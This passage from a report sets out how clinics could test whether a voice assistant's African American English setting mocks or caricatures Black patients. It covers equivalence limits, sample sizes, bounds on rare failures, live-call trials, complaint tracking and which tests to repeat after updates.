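All three models in Sandoval and colleagues' study would have failed this test on the interview texts, although none of their mockery scores differed significantly from people's. GPT-4o mini scored 0.31 points worse than the people, and Llama 3 scored 0.42 points worse. Mixtral scored only 0.14 points worse, but its true gap could plausibly have been as large as 0.37, given about 120 ratings for each set of texts and a standard deviation of 1.1.

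The 0.25 limit also needs a justification. It could mean that one listener in four moved a single step along the scale, or that one in 16 went from strongly disagreeing that the assistant was mocking to strongly agreeing. Patients might accept the first and not the second, so the team should also report the share of listeners who gave each answer. (Cooper and colleagues recommend statistical tests based on the order of such ratings, which would be a useful check on the averages.)

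Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a limit use the smallest difference they have the resources to detect. EMA says it is not good practice to choose an arbitrary limit because it is achievable, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. EMA's advice is better for a company, because Lakens's rule would let a company with a smaller budget permit more mockery. The clinics should ask Black patients what limit they would accept before calculating the cost of the test.

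Most results for smaller groups will be too imprecise to support a pass. With 17 listeners from Michigan per version, the upper limit on the difference would be about 0.24 points above the observed difference, so Michigan could pass only if the assistant scored almost the same as the actor or better. The team should publish each region's result with its margin of error and recruit more people wherever the scores look bad. Listeners over 50 can be tested separately because there are 35 of them per version.

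### Too little dialect and too much

A mockery score is a problem only if it is worse than the actor's. A difference in dialect strength can be a problem in either direction, because too little AAE makes the setting pointless and too much makes it a caricature.

Listeners who hear the AAE versions rate the amount of dialect from -2 (far too little for the call) to +2 (far too much). The team then uses an equivalence test to check whether the assistant's average rating is within 0.25 points of the actor's. Lakens describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out a difference below -0.25, and the other has to rule out a difference above +0.25. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie between those limits.

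Suppose the assistant scores 0.15 points higher than the actor. With 50 listeners per version, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.29, and the assistant fails because its AAE may be too strong. It would have passed a test that checked only for too little dialect.

Two limits require more listeners. Under the same assumptions, the formula in Lakens gives about 332 independent ratings per version, or 49 listeners, so the clinics recruit 50. This also raises an equally good assistant's chance of passing the mockery test from 80 to about 91 per cent.

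An average can still look right when some listeners answer "too much" and others "too little", or when some features are overused and others underused, so the team also needs the spread of answers and the feature counts.

### Rare failures

A good average score can hide an occasional mocking reply. To look for such replies, the team generates 300 separate conversations from the kinds of questions patients ask, picks one reply at random from each, and has several Black listeners judge each of the 300 replies.

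Finding no mocking replies would not mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean replies rule out rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

- Upper limit = 3 ÷ number of independent samples

If the assistant gives 10,000 replies a week, a 1 per cent rate would mean 100 mocking replies a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 replies in which listeners found no mockery. The limit also assumes that listeners notice every mocking reply. If they notice only four in five, it rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

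The samples must also be independent. Three hundred replies from 15 long conversations would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent ones, because a model that has started producing a caricature will probably continue it. De Timmerman and colleagues make a similar point about their segments of human conversation, some of which came from the same interview and shared speakers.

If the team finds a mocking reply and fixes the cause, it has to draw 300 new conversations, because retesting the old ones would show only that the fix worked on cases the team already knew about.

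### Live calls

Recorded clips are cheap to test. At $15 an hour, the top rate in *Finding A Voice*, half-hour sessions for 350 people would cost $2,625 in fees. *Finding A Voice* puts the cost of live testing about ten times higher, so it makes sense to use clips to remove the worst faults before patients talk to the assistant. But clips leave out most of what happens in a call. Listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*.

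The clinics could ask 60 Black patients to hold three 15-minute calls each over a month, with a nurse available. They would rate the assistant after the first five minutes and again at the end. Comparing the two scores would show whether a phrase that sounded friendly once became irritating by the sixth time. The later calls would show whether the novelty had worn off.

Some calls should include emotional requests. A patient might say that her brother has just had a stroke, or admit to missing a week of tablets. "Good for you", a kind reply to a good reading, would be cruel after that admission, and the tone of voice could make even a suitable reply sound sarcastic. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) varies pitch, timing and intensity separately in synthetic speech to find out which of them listeners hear as sarcasm. The clinics can use the same method on a worrying reply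 by keeping its words the same and changing only its delivery.

Patients should also ask for jokes, with AAE on and off, because the request may lead the model to play a stock character. Afterwards, the team should ask patients how the replies felt. Emotion-detection software is a poor substitute, since Teleki and colleagues report that models trained on emotion labels assigned by outsiders transfer poorly to the emotions people report themselves.

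Many patients will switch varieties during a call, perhaps using AAE while chatting and mainstream English when reading out a number. The assistant should understand both and keep the wording the patient chose until asked to change it. Testers can ask the same 50 medical questions in each variety and have a nurse compare the advice without knowing which version produced it. Any difference in the advice is a reason to delay the release, however natural the replies sound.

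### Complaints and updates

Patients should be able to say "that sounded wrong" at any point in a call and agree to let the clinics keep a recording, because few people who feel mocked will look for a complaints form. The team needs the patient's settings, the software version and the audio, since a transcript would not show a sarcastic tone. Many patients will turn AAE off, change the voice or hang up early instead of complaining, so the team should also track how often they do.

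Raw complaint totals would be misleading if few patients use AAE. Twelve complaints from 2,000 calls with AAE (6 per thousand) are more worrying than 30 from 20,000 calls in mainstream English (1.5 per thousand). If a panel of Black listeners confirms that a reply was mocking, the clinics should turn off AAE wording until they find the cause. Patients can keep the Black voice unless the voice itself was the problem.

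Complaints can't replace testing after an update, when patients would be the first to hear any new fault. What the team repeats depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model or prompt | Feature counts, medical meaning, mockery, dialect strength and rare failures |
| Voice software | Blind recognition, mockery, dialect strength and emotional requests |
| Speech recogniser | Errors for AAE speakers and live calls |
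| One model that does all three jobs | Everything |

Cooper and colleagues warn that average opinion scores from separate listening tests aren't comparable, because they depend on the surrounding clips and other circumstances. So the team can't compare the new scores directly with last year's. Each new test should include the actor's original recordings and the same caricature. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* used fixed high and low examples in this way to put several experiments on one scale.

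The limit should also remain relative to the actor. If each update only had to come within 0.25 points of the version before it, four updates could make the assistant a full point more mocking without any of them failing.
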